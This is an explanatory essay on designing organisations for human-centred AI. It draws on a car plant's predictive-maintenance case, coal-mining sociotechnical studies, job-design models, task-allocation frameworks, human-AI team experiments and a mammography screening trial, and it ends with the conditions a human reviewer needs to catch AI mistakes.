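# Human-centred AI as a goal of organisational design: task allocation, oversight, autonomy and skills

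## What does human-centred AI mean for an organisation?

Human-centred AI is the aim of designing and using artificial intelligence so that people keep influence over the work, use and develop their abilities, and have their needs respected. Much of the research under this name studies one person using one system. For an organisation, the aim also applies to organisational design, which means deciding who does which work, who holds which duties and rights, and how people coordinate. A company or public agency that introduces AI makes these decisions, even if it does not notice.

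### A warning about a machine

The chassis division of a German car manufacturer, with about 1,500 staff, wanted to repair its machines before they broke down. Herrmann (2026) describes the case in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, drawing on company documents and interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. Sensors on the machines collected data continuously. When the readings crossed a threshold, the software warned the plant operator, who decided whether the warning mattered. At first, staff wrote the rules behind the warnings from their own experience. This approach soon reached its limits, and machine learning, where software finds patterns in the data, seemed the better way to create the rules.

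During testing, many of the warnings had no real cause. Operators still had to go to the machine and inspect it each time, so they began to collect the warnings and rank them by urgency. Somebody also had to correct the thresholds. Middle managers considered letting only a few "key users" do this, partly because they feared that other employees would tamper with the settings to avoid maintenance work. The operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines to judge them, and some interviewees expected the key users to be overburdened.

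Managers had to choose who may dismiss a warning, who may change the rule that produced it, and how much working time to allow for an inspection. The software could not determine these choices, because the same warnings on the same screen are compatible with either arrangement and with several others. The choices change an operator's job considerably.

### Five goals, three levels

Herrmann, a researcher in work science at the University of Bochum, characterises human-centred AI by five goals:

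1. AI supports people's autonomy and creativity.
2. People can use their experience, knowledge and skills, and develop them further.
3. The arrangement supports people's interests, needs and values, such as fairness and wellbeing.
4. People understand how the AI produces its output well enough to influence and control it.
5. People experience themselves as augmented by the AI and in the lead.

The goals do not specify which people they apply to. The key-user scheme serves several of them very well for key users, who retain challenging work and real control, but does the reverse for operators. Herrmann concludes that the scheme fosters control "but only for a few". The question of whom the goals should serve does not arise when designing a screen for an individual user, because there is only one person to consider.

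Herrmann separates three levels at which to pursue the goals. The individual workspace includes the screen, the software's functions and the user's skills; a design question at this level is whether the warning displays the sensor reading that triggered it. The organisation includes roles, workflows and communication, and so covers who has the right to change a threshold. Society includes laws, cultural norms and economic conditions. Herrmann finds that most research on human-centred AI addresses the individual workspace and rarely treats the organisation systematically.

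### Coal mines and the idea of a choice

The idea that an organisation can choose how people work with a machine is much older than AI. It took shape in British coal mining after the Second World War, when the mines were mechanising but productivity failed to keep pace and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, revisited his old colliery and found a seam that was worked in an unusual way. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, his colleague Trist (1981) describes the groups of miners they saw there, who swapped roles and shifts among themselves and managed their affairs with very little supervision. Accidents were infrequent and output was high. In the rest of the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had split the work into single tasks, each done by one man, and left the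 coordination to supervisors.

Managers at the regional coal board thought the new arrangement would work only on the short coal faces of that seam. A later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, *Alternative Work Organizations*, tested this by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own main task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single group, shared their pay equally and planned their own rotation through tasks and shifts.

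On the conventional face, the men who cut the coal were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some of it for the next group to dig out. That group was paid by the ton and set its roof supports with little thought for the men who would have to remove them. Activity outside the production cycle took about 32 per cent of working time on this face, most of it work that one group had made for another, compared with less than 1 per cent on the composite face. Absence was 20.0 per cent of possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the composite face. The conventional face produced 78 per cent of its estimated potential, even after allowing for its poorer haulage, while the composite face produced 95 per cent.

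Trist and colleagues concede that a single pair of faces can establish the direction of the result but perhaps not its size. Pay also complicates the comparison, because 42 per cent of possible earnings on the composite face depended on what the whole team produced, which gave the men a financial reason to make life easier for each other. A second comparison in the same study avoids this problem by using two composite faces in one pit, under one pay agreement. The men on one face tended to stick to a main task and a workplace, while those on the other moved around freely. The second team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the workload rose sharply, absence went up in the first team and stayed level in the second. So the way the men divided the work seems to have had an effect of its own, but a much smaller one than the first comparison suggests.

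These studies led to sociotechnical design, which means designing the technology, people's work and the organisation together instead of fitting people to a finished technology. The Tavistock researchers first described the aim as the best match between the social and technical sides. Their Australian colleague Fred Emery later restated it as joint optimisation. In Trist's account, machinery follows the laws of nature and people have purposes, but each side needs the other to turn inputs into outputs. Perfecting only one side therefore makes the organisation as a whole work less well.

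The findings hardly spread. The regional board stopped the first study because it feared that giving groups more autonomy would shift power. In 1958 the National Coal Board received a report on the longwall research and did not dispute the results, but set them aside for other priorities. This account comes from Trist, who took part in the research and was telling his own side. He also offers a psychoanalytic explanation, that innovators attract envy, but his material better fits a simpler one, that people with power did not want to lose it. When he asked a union leader in Ahmedabad, India, why other textile mills had not copied a successful experiment with self-managing groups, the leader said the owners did not want to share the power.

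### What makes a job worth having

The Tavistock group studied teams, while research in the United States on work design (the content and organisation of a person's tasks, responsibilities and relationships at work) concentrated more on the single job. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, proposed the model that became standard and tested it on 658 employees. In the model, five job characteristics produce three psychological states, which give people their own motivation to work well. The last column below applies the model to the maintenance case.

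| Characteristic | Meaning | Why it matters | In the maintenance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job calls on different skills | Work feels meaningful | Falls if the operator only confirms alarms |
| Task identity | The person completes a whole piece of work | Work feels meaningful | Falls if the operator inspects but never hears how the repair went |
| Task significance | The work affects other people | Work feels meaningful | Rises if the operator can see which breakdowns a good decision prevented |
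| Autonomy | The person decides on methods and timing | The person feels responsible for the result | Depends on the right to dismiss or postpone a warning |
| Feedback | The work itself reveals how well it went | The person knows the result | Rises if a log records which warnings proved correct |

Hackman and Oldham combine the five in one score:

*Motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback*

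In this model, autonomy multiplies the rest of the score, so an employer cannot take away people's control over their work and make up for it with more interesting tasks. Each characteristic is scored from 1 to 7, and a job that scores 5 on all of them has a motivating potential of 125. If a new system cuts autonomy to 1 and changes nothing else, the motivating potential drops to 25. Raising variety, identity and significance to the maximum of 7 would then raise it only to 35. The model also allows for differences in how strongly people respond to a demanding job.

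Trist sets out a similar list of six needs that Emery had drawn up. Like Hackman and Oldham's model, it includes variety and a personal area of decision. It also includes continued learning, social support and recognition, and the sense that the job leads to a desirable future. The need to keep learning is an important addition for AI, because a job can score well on all five of Hackman and Oldham's characteristics today and still teach the person nothing new.

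### What the organisation adds to a good interface

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman did much to popularise the term "human-centred AI". His main argument is that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for a high level of both. For example, a phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what picture to take. Shneiderman therefore prefers to treat AI as a powerful tool that its user controls, and is wary of presenting it as a teammate.

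The tool view is attractive for the car plant because the operator reads the output, draws her own conclusions about the machine and needs little more from the company than training. Herrmann agrees that this view emphasises the user's autonomy and keeps organisational effort low, but he points out that it presupposes that the tool's functions are reliable. When they are not, as in the car plant, where the warnings were often wrong, a user with no routine for getting explanations or consulting colleagues may find the complexity of the AI overwhelming.

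An operator with a "dismiss" button on her screen also needs time to find out whether to press it. She must know that her foreman will back her if she overrides the system, and the repair crew must be able to understand why an alarm led to nothing. Only the organisation can provide these conditions. Herrmann and Pfeiffer use the phrase "keeping the organisation in the loop" for the management, training, communication and quality practices that let people question and change what the AI does. Herrmann's ten patterns of AI use are different ways of organising these practices.

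There is experimental evidence that the way a firm organises work around AI can improve or worsen its results. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, ran a field experiment with sales experts in a multinational pharmaceutical firm, varying the work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives around the use of AI. Experts whose arrangements suited their way of thinking sold significantly more. Those who used AI under arrangements that did not suit them sold less than the control group, apparently because their roles had become unclear or contradictory. The experiment covers only one firm and one occupation, though, and its outcome is sales, so it does not show whether the experts gained autonomy or skill.

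### Automation, augmentation and the loop

Automation means that AI performs a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that a person performs the task with help from AI. Both terms apply best to tasks rather than whole jobs. In *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, Parker and Grote (2020) criticise well-known forecasts of job losses for overlooking that technology usually takes over some tasks and leaves other parts of the job in place. A maintenance system might order spare parts automatically while the operator uses sensor data to work out what is wrong with the machine. Her job then combines automation and augmentation. Task allocation, the decision about which tasks or parts of tasks go to people, AI or both, determines the mix.

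Handing over a task can also create new ones. In the car plant, operators kept their duties of preparing production runs, supplying parts and doing basic repairs. The system also required them to respond to warnings and document every action, partly so that a learning system could later use the records. Such additions may enrich a job or clutter it, depending on what else the job involves.

A human in the loop takes part in each decision, or must approve it before it takes effect. In monitoring, a person watches a process that runs without them and steps in when something looks wrong. This counts as human oversight if, and only if, the person has the ability and the authority to correct, override or stop the system.

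The label "in the loop" can cover very different jobs. Herrmann contrasts two ways of handling a maintenance warning. In the first, nearly every warning counts as real. The AI proposes a solution, the workflow assigns a time slot, staff and spare parts, and a supervisor approves each step. The supervisor is formally in the loop, but he handles alerts from many machines, the work is monotonous, and he lacks the experience that comes from looking after any one of them, so he may well come to trust the system too much. In the second, the operator drives the work and the AI contributes to it. Either the sensors or the operator can raise a suspicion. The operator checks it against the AI and at the machine, then decides whether to repair, prepare a repair or drop the matter.

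A 1990 study of computer-controlled manufacturing equipment by Wall and colleagues, cited by Parker and Grote, suggests that the difference has consequences. When operators had the authority to deal with problems themselves, the equipment performed better and the operators reported higher wellbeing than when they only monitored it and called in specialists. The advantage was largest where the process was unpredictable. Managers faced much the same choice about operators' authority as they do with AI systems, although these machines did not learn from data.

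### Priority or balance?

People who accept all five goals can still disagree about how much weight to give them. The engineer and trade unionist Mike Cooley held that human needs must come first when an organisation divides work between people and machines. Work design research in the tradition of joint optimisation seeks to balance those needs with productivity. Herrmann endorses both positions in the same paragraph without reconciling them.

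In the coal mines, the arrangement that suited the men also produced more coal, so the interests of workers and organisation did not conflict. When they do conflict, the two positions can lead to different decisions. Suppose the car plant's system improves until it identifies real faults as reliably as the operators do, and more cheaply. An organisation that balances the two interests could hand the diagnosis over to the system entirely if the savings were large enough. On Cooley's view, it would have to keep that work with the operators or find them something of comparable worth.

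Joint optimisation gives less protection than its supporters may expect when software can complete a task alone. Emery's argument depends on the premise that the technical and social sides need each other to produce anything. That premise fails for such a task, and ignoring people's needs there may not reduce output. Herrmann argues that the more an arrangement allows for AI being unreliable and incomplete, the more it draws on human strengths, so better AI weakens this argument too. Anyone who still wants to protect the work at that point has to argue that human needs matter for their own sake, which was Cooley's starting point.

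Cooley's rule sets no limit on acceptable inefficiency and gives no way to resolve conflicts between the needs of employees and those of the patients or passengers who depend on their work. A minimum standard is probably more workable. Trist mentions a Norwegian law of 1976 that gave workers the right to demand jobs meeting Emery's six needs. Under a rule like that, human needs take priority up to a certain level, above which the organisation may weigh them against its other aims.

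### Is the term too loose?

A sceptic could still object that "human-centred" fits almost any use of AI. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) provides good evidence for this objection. Herrmann searched ten years of literature, narrowed 795 publications down to 13, and added five from their reference lists. From these 18 he extracted 44 aspects of human-centred AI in eight groups, ranging from transparency and privacy to sustainable development. With so many aspects to pick from, a company will nearly always find one that its system satisfies. Some of the aspects also conflict. Guidelines on safety call for accurate and correct output, while others call for several varied outputs, including imperfect ones, so that people can choose between them.

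The five goals are more precise, but they are still open to the objection because both the key-user scheme and the operators' alternative keep a human in control. The fifth goal is the weakest, since it requires only that people feel they are in the lead, and a well-made interface could produce that feeling while the software makes every important decision. Herrmann acknowledges that his patterns lack empirical support and that methods for measuring the goals are still missing.

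The remedy is to say beforehand what would count as failure, as the coal researchers did. Their hypothesis would stand only if the composite face outperformed the conventional one and the more fully composite team also outperformed the less composite one. An organisation can do something similar with existing instruments. *The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974) provides a questionnaire for diagnosing jobs and evaluating attempts to redesign them, along with a separate rating form for supervisors or outside observers. The separate form helps with the problem of the fifth goal. If operators report plenty of autonomy but an observer can find no decision that is theirs, something is wrong. Herrmann's eight heuristics for evaluating sociotechnical systems could serve as a further check.

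For the car plant, such a test could be modest. Before the system goes live, the division records how operators and observers rate autonomy, variety and feedback in the job, and how well operators find faults on their own. It also records which warnings operators may dismiss and which thresholds they may change. A year later, it repeats the measurements and checks how often operators used those rights. If the ratings have fallen, or operators can no longer find a fault with the software switched off, the deployment was not human-centred, even if it reduced breakdowns.

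## How should tasks be divided between people and AI?

The dispute in the car plant was about who may dismiss a warning. It arose from an earlier decision to have software watch the machines and people go and inspect them. Engineers and psychologists have proposed rules for such decisions since the 1950s. Applied to the same job, these rules lead to quite different divisions of work, and most don't take into account what kind of job is left for the person.

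### Leftovers and lists

The simplest rule is to automate everything the technology can handle and leave people the rest. Few organisations would announce this as a policy, but they drift into it when every new system has to pay for itself in saved labour. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who tries to get rid of the operator still leaves her the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose those tasks to fit together or to suit one person. In the car plant, the operator might keep the walk to the machine, which no robot can do, and the few faults that the software fails to classify, which are probably the hardest. The rule also sets no limit on automation, so every improvement in AI leaves people with less to do.

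In a 1951 report on air traffic control, a team led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts suggested giving each task to people or machines, whichever did it better. The team considered people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. It considered machines better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, calculation, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it.

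Machines now do better at several items that Fitts's list assigned to people, including large memory and much of pattern recognition. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. To compare a person with a machine on some function, an engineer must first describe the function precisely, and an engineer who can do that can usually build a machine that performs it better. A fair comparison therefore tends to assign every function to the machine. Machine learning strengthens Jordan's point, because a developer now needs only examples and a way to score the results, not a precise description. Fitts's rule also considers tasks one at a time, so applying it can leave an operator with four unrelated tasks that together make a miserable job, even if she is the best choice for each.

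### How much automation, and at which stage

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let the designer set the degree of automation separately for each, rather than automating all or nothing. For the choice of action they used a scale from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides and acts on its own, whatever the person thinks. The car plant's system automates the first two stages heavily, is at about level 4 for the choice of action, and leaves most of the repair to people.

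A designer choosing levels of automation first considers how each would affect the person's performance, including workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. She then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be. Parasuraman and his colleagues accepted high levels for gathering and analysing information if the system was reliable, but advised against them for risky decisions.

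The scheme is much more useful than a list, but it assumes that the stages are fairly separate. An operator who sees only the readings the software has selected still formally chooses the action, but the earlier stages have narrowed her choice. A language model that reads a case file and drafts a recommendation merges three of the four stages into one piece of text. The scheme also treats workload and skill mainly as conditions for good performance, so a dull job that people do reliably would meet its criteria.

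### Is the rest a job?

Gudela Grote and colleagues in Zurich developed KOMPASS, a complementary design method for automated production, on the premise that people and machines differ in kind and can make up for each other's weaknesses. Analysts examine a proposed division of work at three levels. For the work group, they ask whether it has a complete task and can handle disturbances itself. For the individual job, they look at completeness, variety, planning and decisions, contact with others and opportunities to learn. For the person and the machine together, they ask whether the operator can follow what the process is doing, whether her authority matches her responsibility, whether tasks can move between her and the machine as the situation changes, and how tightly the machine controls her pace.

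Suppose the software in the car plant is best at diagnosing faults, a planner at scheduling repairs, and the operator at checking a machine on the spot. Fitts's rule would divide the work accordingly. This division would do worse under KOMPASS, because the operator would no longer have a whole task. Alternatively, she could identify a suspected fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and learn how the repair went, while the software supplied readings and ordered the parts.

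Some evidence suggests that people want something like this. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* reports a survey on 100 tasks, which found little preference for full AI control and a strong preference for designs in which people lead and AI assists. But the tasks came from academic papers, media portrayals of AI and everyday life, so the answers are weak evidence of what a claims handler wants from her own job.

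KOMPASS provides many criteria but no way to trade them off against each other, so an organisation cannot use it to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more complete job. There is also little research on whether dividing work by such criteria is worthwhile. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centric work and found that 87 dealt with psychosocial outcomes, but only four with how firms divide cognitive tasks between people and AI within a workflow.

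### AI alone, AI as adviser, or no AI

*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) offers a framework for assessing which division of work produces good results in judgement tasks, where an answer is right or wrong. It compares three arrangements: the AI decides alone, a person decides with the AI's advice, or a person decides without AI.

How an organisation should divide tasks between people and AI depends on two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity exists when people and AI are good at different tasks, so the organisation gains by giving each task to whichever does it better. Within-task complementarity applies when a person does a task with advice from AI, and it is high if the person tends to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

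The argument needs four probabilities:

- *a*: the AI is right
- *h*: the person is right without advice
- *c*: a person who would have been wrong accepts correct advice
- *w*: a person who would have been right gives way to wrong advice

If the AI and the person make their errors independently of each other on a given type of task, then:

*Accuracy with advice = a × [h + c(1 − h)] + (1 − a) × h(1 − w)*

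The first term covers cases in which the AI is right and the person either knew the answer or accepts the correction. The second covers cases in which the AI is wrong and the person keeps her own correct answer.

From this, Fügener and colleagues derive limits for each arrangement. They measure the relative strength of the AI by comparing the two sets of odds:

*R = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)]*

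If people accept correct advice more readily than wrong advice, a person should work alone when *R* is below *w ÷ c*, and the AI should work alone when *R* is above *(1 − w) ÷ (1 − c)*. Between those limits, a person with advice does best. If people follow wrong advice just as readily as correct advice, *w* equals *c* and both limits become 1, so there is no middle range. The organisation then does at least as well by using the stronger of the person and the AI alone as by giving the person advice.

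In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month. When its officials would have been wrong on their own and the AI's advice is correct, they accept it 70 per cent of the time. When they would have been right and the advice is wrong, they follow it 30 per cent of the time. These rates give limits of 0.43 and 2.33.

| Type of application | Number | AI alone | Official alone | Official with advice | R | Best arrangement |
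|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 98% | 93% | 97.2% | 3.7 | AI alone |
| Mixed | 250 | 80% | 80% | 86.4% | 1.0 | Official with advice |
| Unusual | 150 | 50% | 80% | 75% | 0.25 | Official alone |

The office gets 863 applications right if the AI decides them all, 878 if officials decide without AI, and 912 if officials have AI advice on every case. Sorting the applications by type raises the figure to 924, with officials handling only 400 cases.

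The office could spend part of the time it saves on the unusual applications. If three officials judged each of these independently and took a majority vote, accuracy on them would rise from 80 to almost 90 per cent. The office would then get 938 applications right a month with 700 human judgements, instead of the 1,000 judgements needed when each official decides alone.

The advice is only worth having if officials can tell when to reject it. Suppose that, under time pressure, they give way to wrong advice 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy on mixed applications falls to 80 per cent, which either side would have achieved alone. On unusual applications it falls to 59 per cent, far below what the officials can do unaided. (The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.)

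### The image experiment

Fügener and colleagues tested the framework on data from an August 2019 experiment. Participants recruited online sorted 100 images into ten classes, such as different breeds of dog. One group of 146 people worked alone, and another 160 received recommendations from an image-recognition model that was right on 77 of the images. They then simulated an organisation limited to an average of one human judgement per image, and used the model's certainty to allocate the work.

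The best division gave the 64 easiest images to the AI alone, each of the next 16 to one person with AI advice, and each of the other 20 to four or five people without AI. Compared with one unaided person per image, this division raised accuracy by 19.51 percentage points, AI advice on every image raised it by 11.71 points, and full automation raised it by 8.89 points.

Most of that gain came from replacing people where the AI was strong. In the researchers' breakdown, this substitution accounts for 16.92 points, moving the freed people to other images for 2.97, and advice for −0.39. But advice contributed 6.09 points in a subgroup with high within-task complementarity, so its value depended heavily on how well people used it. Telling a further group of 152 people how certain the AI was made little difference. They gave less weight to wrong advice, but also slightly less to correct advice.

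Two other results matter for job quality. In a subgroup where the AI was clearly stronger than the people, full automation gained 25.94 points and the mixed division 25.55, so accuracy gave no reason to keep anyone involved. When the researchers extended the model to cases where a person's time is useful elsewhere, more tasks shifted to automation, including some that the person would have done slightly better. The calculation does not include the worth of the job itself. An organisation that wants to protect it has to add a constraint, for instance that every official keeps a mix of cases and follows each one to its end.

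The framework also assumes that someone can sort the cases before they are decided. In the 2019 study *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues let either people or the AI delegate image-classification tasks to the other. People and AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated, but not when people did. The most accurate arrangement may therefore be to have software assign the work, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of giving people influence.

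Sorting cases by the AI's certainty can also go wrong when officials have information the AI lacks. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) distinguishes such differences in information from differences in ability. For example, an official may know from a phone call that an applicant has just lost her flat. If that fact is not in the file, the AI may be very certain but wrong. It would therefore make sense to let officials take a case out of the automated stream, whatever its score.

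### What happens when people and AI are combined

Many organisations give everyone an AI adviser without first deciding which tasks should go to people and which to AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of that approach. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

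People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium to large effect. They did worse, however, than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, AI helped people, but the organisation would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

| Comparison with the better of human or AI alone | Effect (Hedges' g) |
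|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Tasks that required a decision between set options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that required people to create something | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| People stronger than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than people alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. For identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people reached 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, but it fits well with Fügener's framework, in which a strong AI should work alone when the person judges poorly.

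Results varied enormously around the average, and laboratory set-ups may not resemble workplaces. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on. The negative result is therefore evidence against the most common way of combining people with AI, while dividing the work between them remains largely untested. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, which matches the image experiment.

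Later work has found gains from a different combination, mixed groups of people and language models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that compared diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models on more than 2,100 written medical cases. Groups of models outperformed 85 per cent of the human diagnosticians, but mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and models made different errors, so one was often right when the other was wrong.

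The researchers simulated these groups by combining diagnoses that people and models had made separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a machine. The combinations in the meta-analysis probably lost much of their accuracy at that step. Because the simulation skipped it, the result is little evidence of how well a doctor would do with an AI adviser. The models are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and nobody treated a patient.

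### A frontier that moves

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the best-known experiment on office work, in which researchers gave 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic assignments in 2023, with or without GPT-4. One assignment consisted of 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better answers. The researchers chose the other assignment, a business problem, because it was beyond the model's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84 per cent solved it correctly, compared with 71 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also received an introduction to writing prompts.

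The assignments looked about equally hard to the consultants, which is why the researchers called the frontier "jagged". The wrong answers were also hard to spot by reading them, since evaluators rated the AI groups' work as more coherent. Both findings are reasons against letting each employee judge which tasks suit the AI, at least if nobody checks the results.

That frontier has since moved. GPT-4 was the strongest model available in June 2023, and current models are far more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Even people who follow the figures closely can underestimate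 progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a newer model had reached about twelve hours. Although she had since joined METR and knew how noisy the estimates were, she considered her forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

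Judgement would probably come first on a new list of human strengths, and there is some evidence for putting it there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Fitts's list also included judgement, alongside abilities that machines have since acquired. These findings describe the models of 2026, so an organisation that permanently assigns judgement tasks to people may have to change that division later.

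A benefits office cannot infer from these figures what its own AI can do. A model that succeeds half the time is not ready to take over a task, and benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 per cent success. Those estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The rate at which horizons grow is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation he tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

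An organisation has to test how it divides tasks on its own cases, and repeat the test when the model changes. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised trials of people alone, AI alone and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. A busy manager will be tempted to drop the human-only group, but without it nobody can tell whether the AI is helping the staff or the staff are hindering the AI.

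### Sorting mammograms by risk

Sweden has tested allocating tasks by risk in a large breast-screening trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's screening programme, although radiologists are scarce. In the trial, called MASAI, an AI system gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University. The system also marked suspicious areas on the image.

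ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports on earlier analyses. The first, published in 2023, showed a 44 per cent fall in the number of readings, which means that nearly nine in ten examinations went to a single reader. A later one, from 2025, showed 29 per cent more cancers detected.

The final analysis counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. It used this measure because finding more cancers does not prove that a programme misses fewer, as some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,915 women whom the trial randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

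| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if the rate was at most 20 per cent higher, and the whole interval lies below that limit. The trial thus shows that AI-supported screening did not miss appreciably more cancers. Its higher sensitivity suggests that it may have missed fewer, but the trial does not establish this.

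In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the work was not fully divided as it was in the image experiment. The AI's score determined how much human attention each mammogram received. This is an attractive compromise for high-stakes work because it saves a great deal of labour without leaving any woman's result to software alone. However, the trial introduced both the sorting and the marks on the images, so its results cannot separate their effects.

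None of these outcomes describes the radiologists' jobs. In comments published by AJMC, a medical news outlet, Gommers suggests that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and so perhaps shorten waiting times for patients. If a hospital uses the time that way, the job may well become more varied. But the accuracy figures would equally support using the time to give each radiologist more mammograms to read, most of them without a colleague's second opinion.

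### Augmentation as a step towards automation

All of these methods divide tasks at a single point in time. Raisch and Krakowski (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* that this misses how automation and augmentation contribute to each other over time. They were responding to advice in popular business books that companies should prefer augmentation, in one case with the slogan "don't automate, augment".

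They argue that augmentation can lead to automation. An organisation can automate a routine task, such as processing invoices, by writing down the rules. For a more complex task nobody can state the rules, so experts have to work with the AI. The experts select examples, examine its output and throw out patterns that are accidental or unfair. In doing so they may arrive at a model good enough to work without them.

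At the bank JP Morgan Chase, experienced human resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of how job candidates would perform, and to remove biased ones. To anyone observing only that year, the project would have looked like a model case of augmentation. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates to make it faster, more consistent and fairer.

Automation also depends on human expertise. If the bank's jobs or applicants change, the old predictors may stop working, and the bank will need people who know how to assess candidates to find new predictors. People who have not done the task for years may have lost the skill. Raisch and Krakowski warn that too much emphasis on either automation or collaboration between people and AI sets off a self-reinforcing cycle that harms the organisation and society. Their argument is theoretical, and the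 case of one bank cannot show how common such cycles are. But it gives an organisation a reason to keep some people practising a task it automates, even if the AI is more accurate at the time.

It also affects what an employer owes the experts who train a system. Raisch and Krakowski note that managers whose jobs are at risk tend to prefer augmentation, while owners interested in efficiency tend to prefer automation. An employer may sincerely promise that AI will "only assist" and still abandon that promise once the experts have taught the system enough. The experts have the most bargaining power before they share their knowledge, so they and the employer should agree then on what work the experts will do if the system can work without them.

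## When does a person in the loop catch the AI's mistakes?

However an organisation divides its tasks, it usually asks somebody to check at least part of what the AI produces. In the benefits office, an official might read each decision that the AI has drafted and click "approve" or "reject". Her click protects applicants only if she notices when a draft is wrong and can do something about it. For that she needs five things:

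| She needs | In the benefits office | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The application and its documents, as well as the draft | She sees only the AI's summary, which omits the fact that would expose the mistake |
| Competence | She could decide the case herself | She has approved drafts for two years and decided nothing on her own |
| Time | Enough minutes to read the file | Her quota assumes that an approval takes twenty seconds |
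| Authority | She can reject a draft without asking anyone | A rejection requires a written justification and her manager's signature |
| A reason to look | Finding a mistake makes some difference to her | Her last 200 drafts were fine, and nobody can tell whether she read them |

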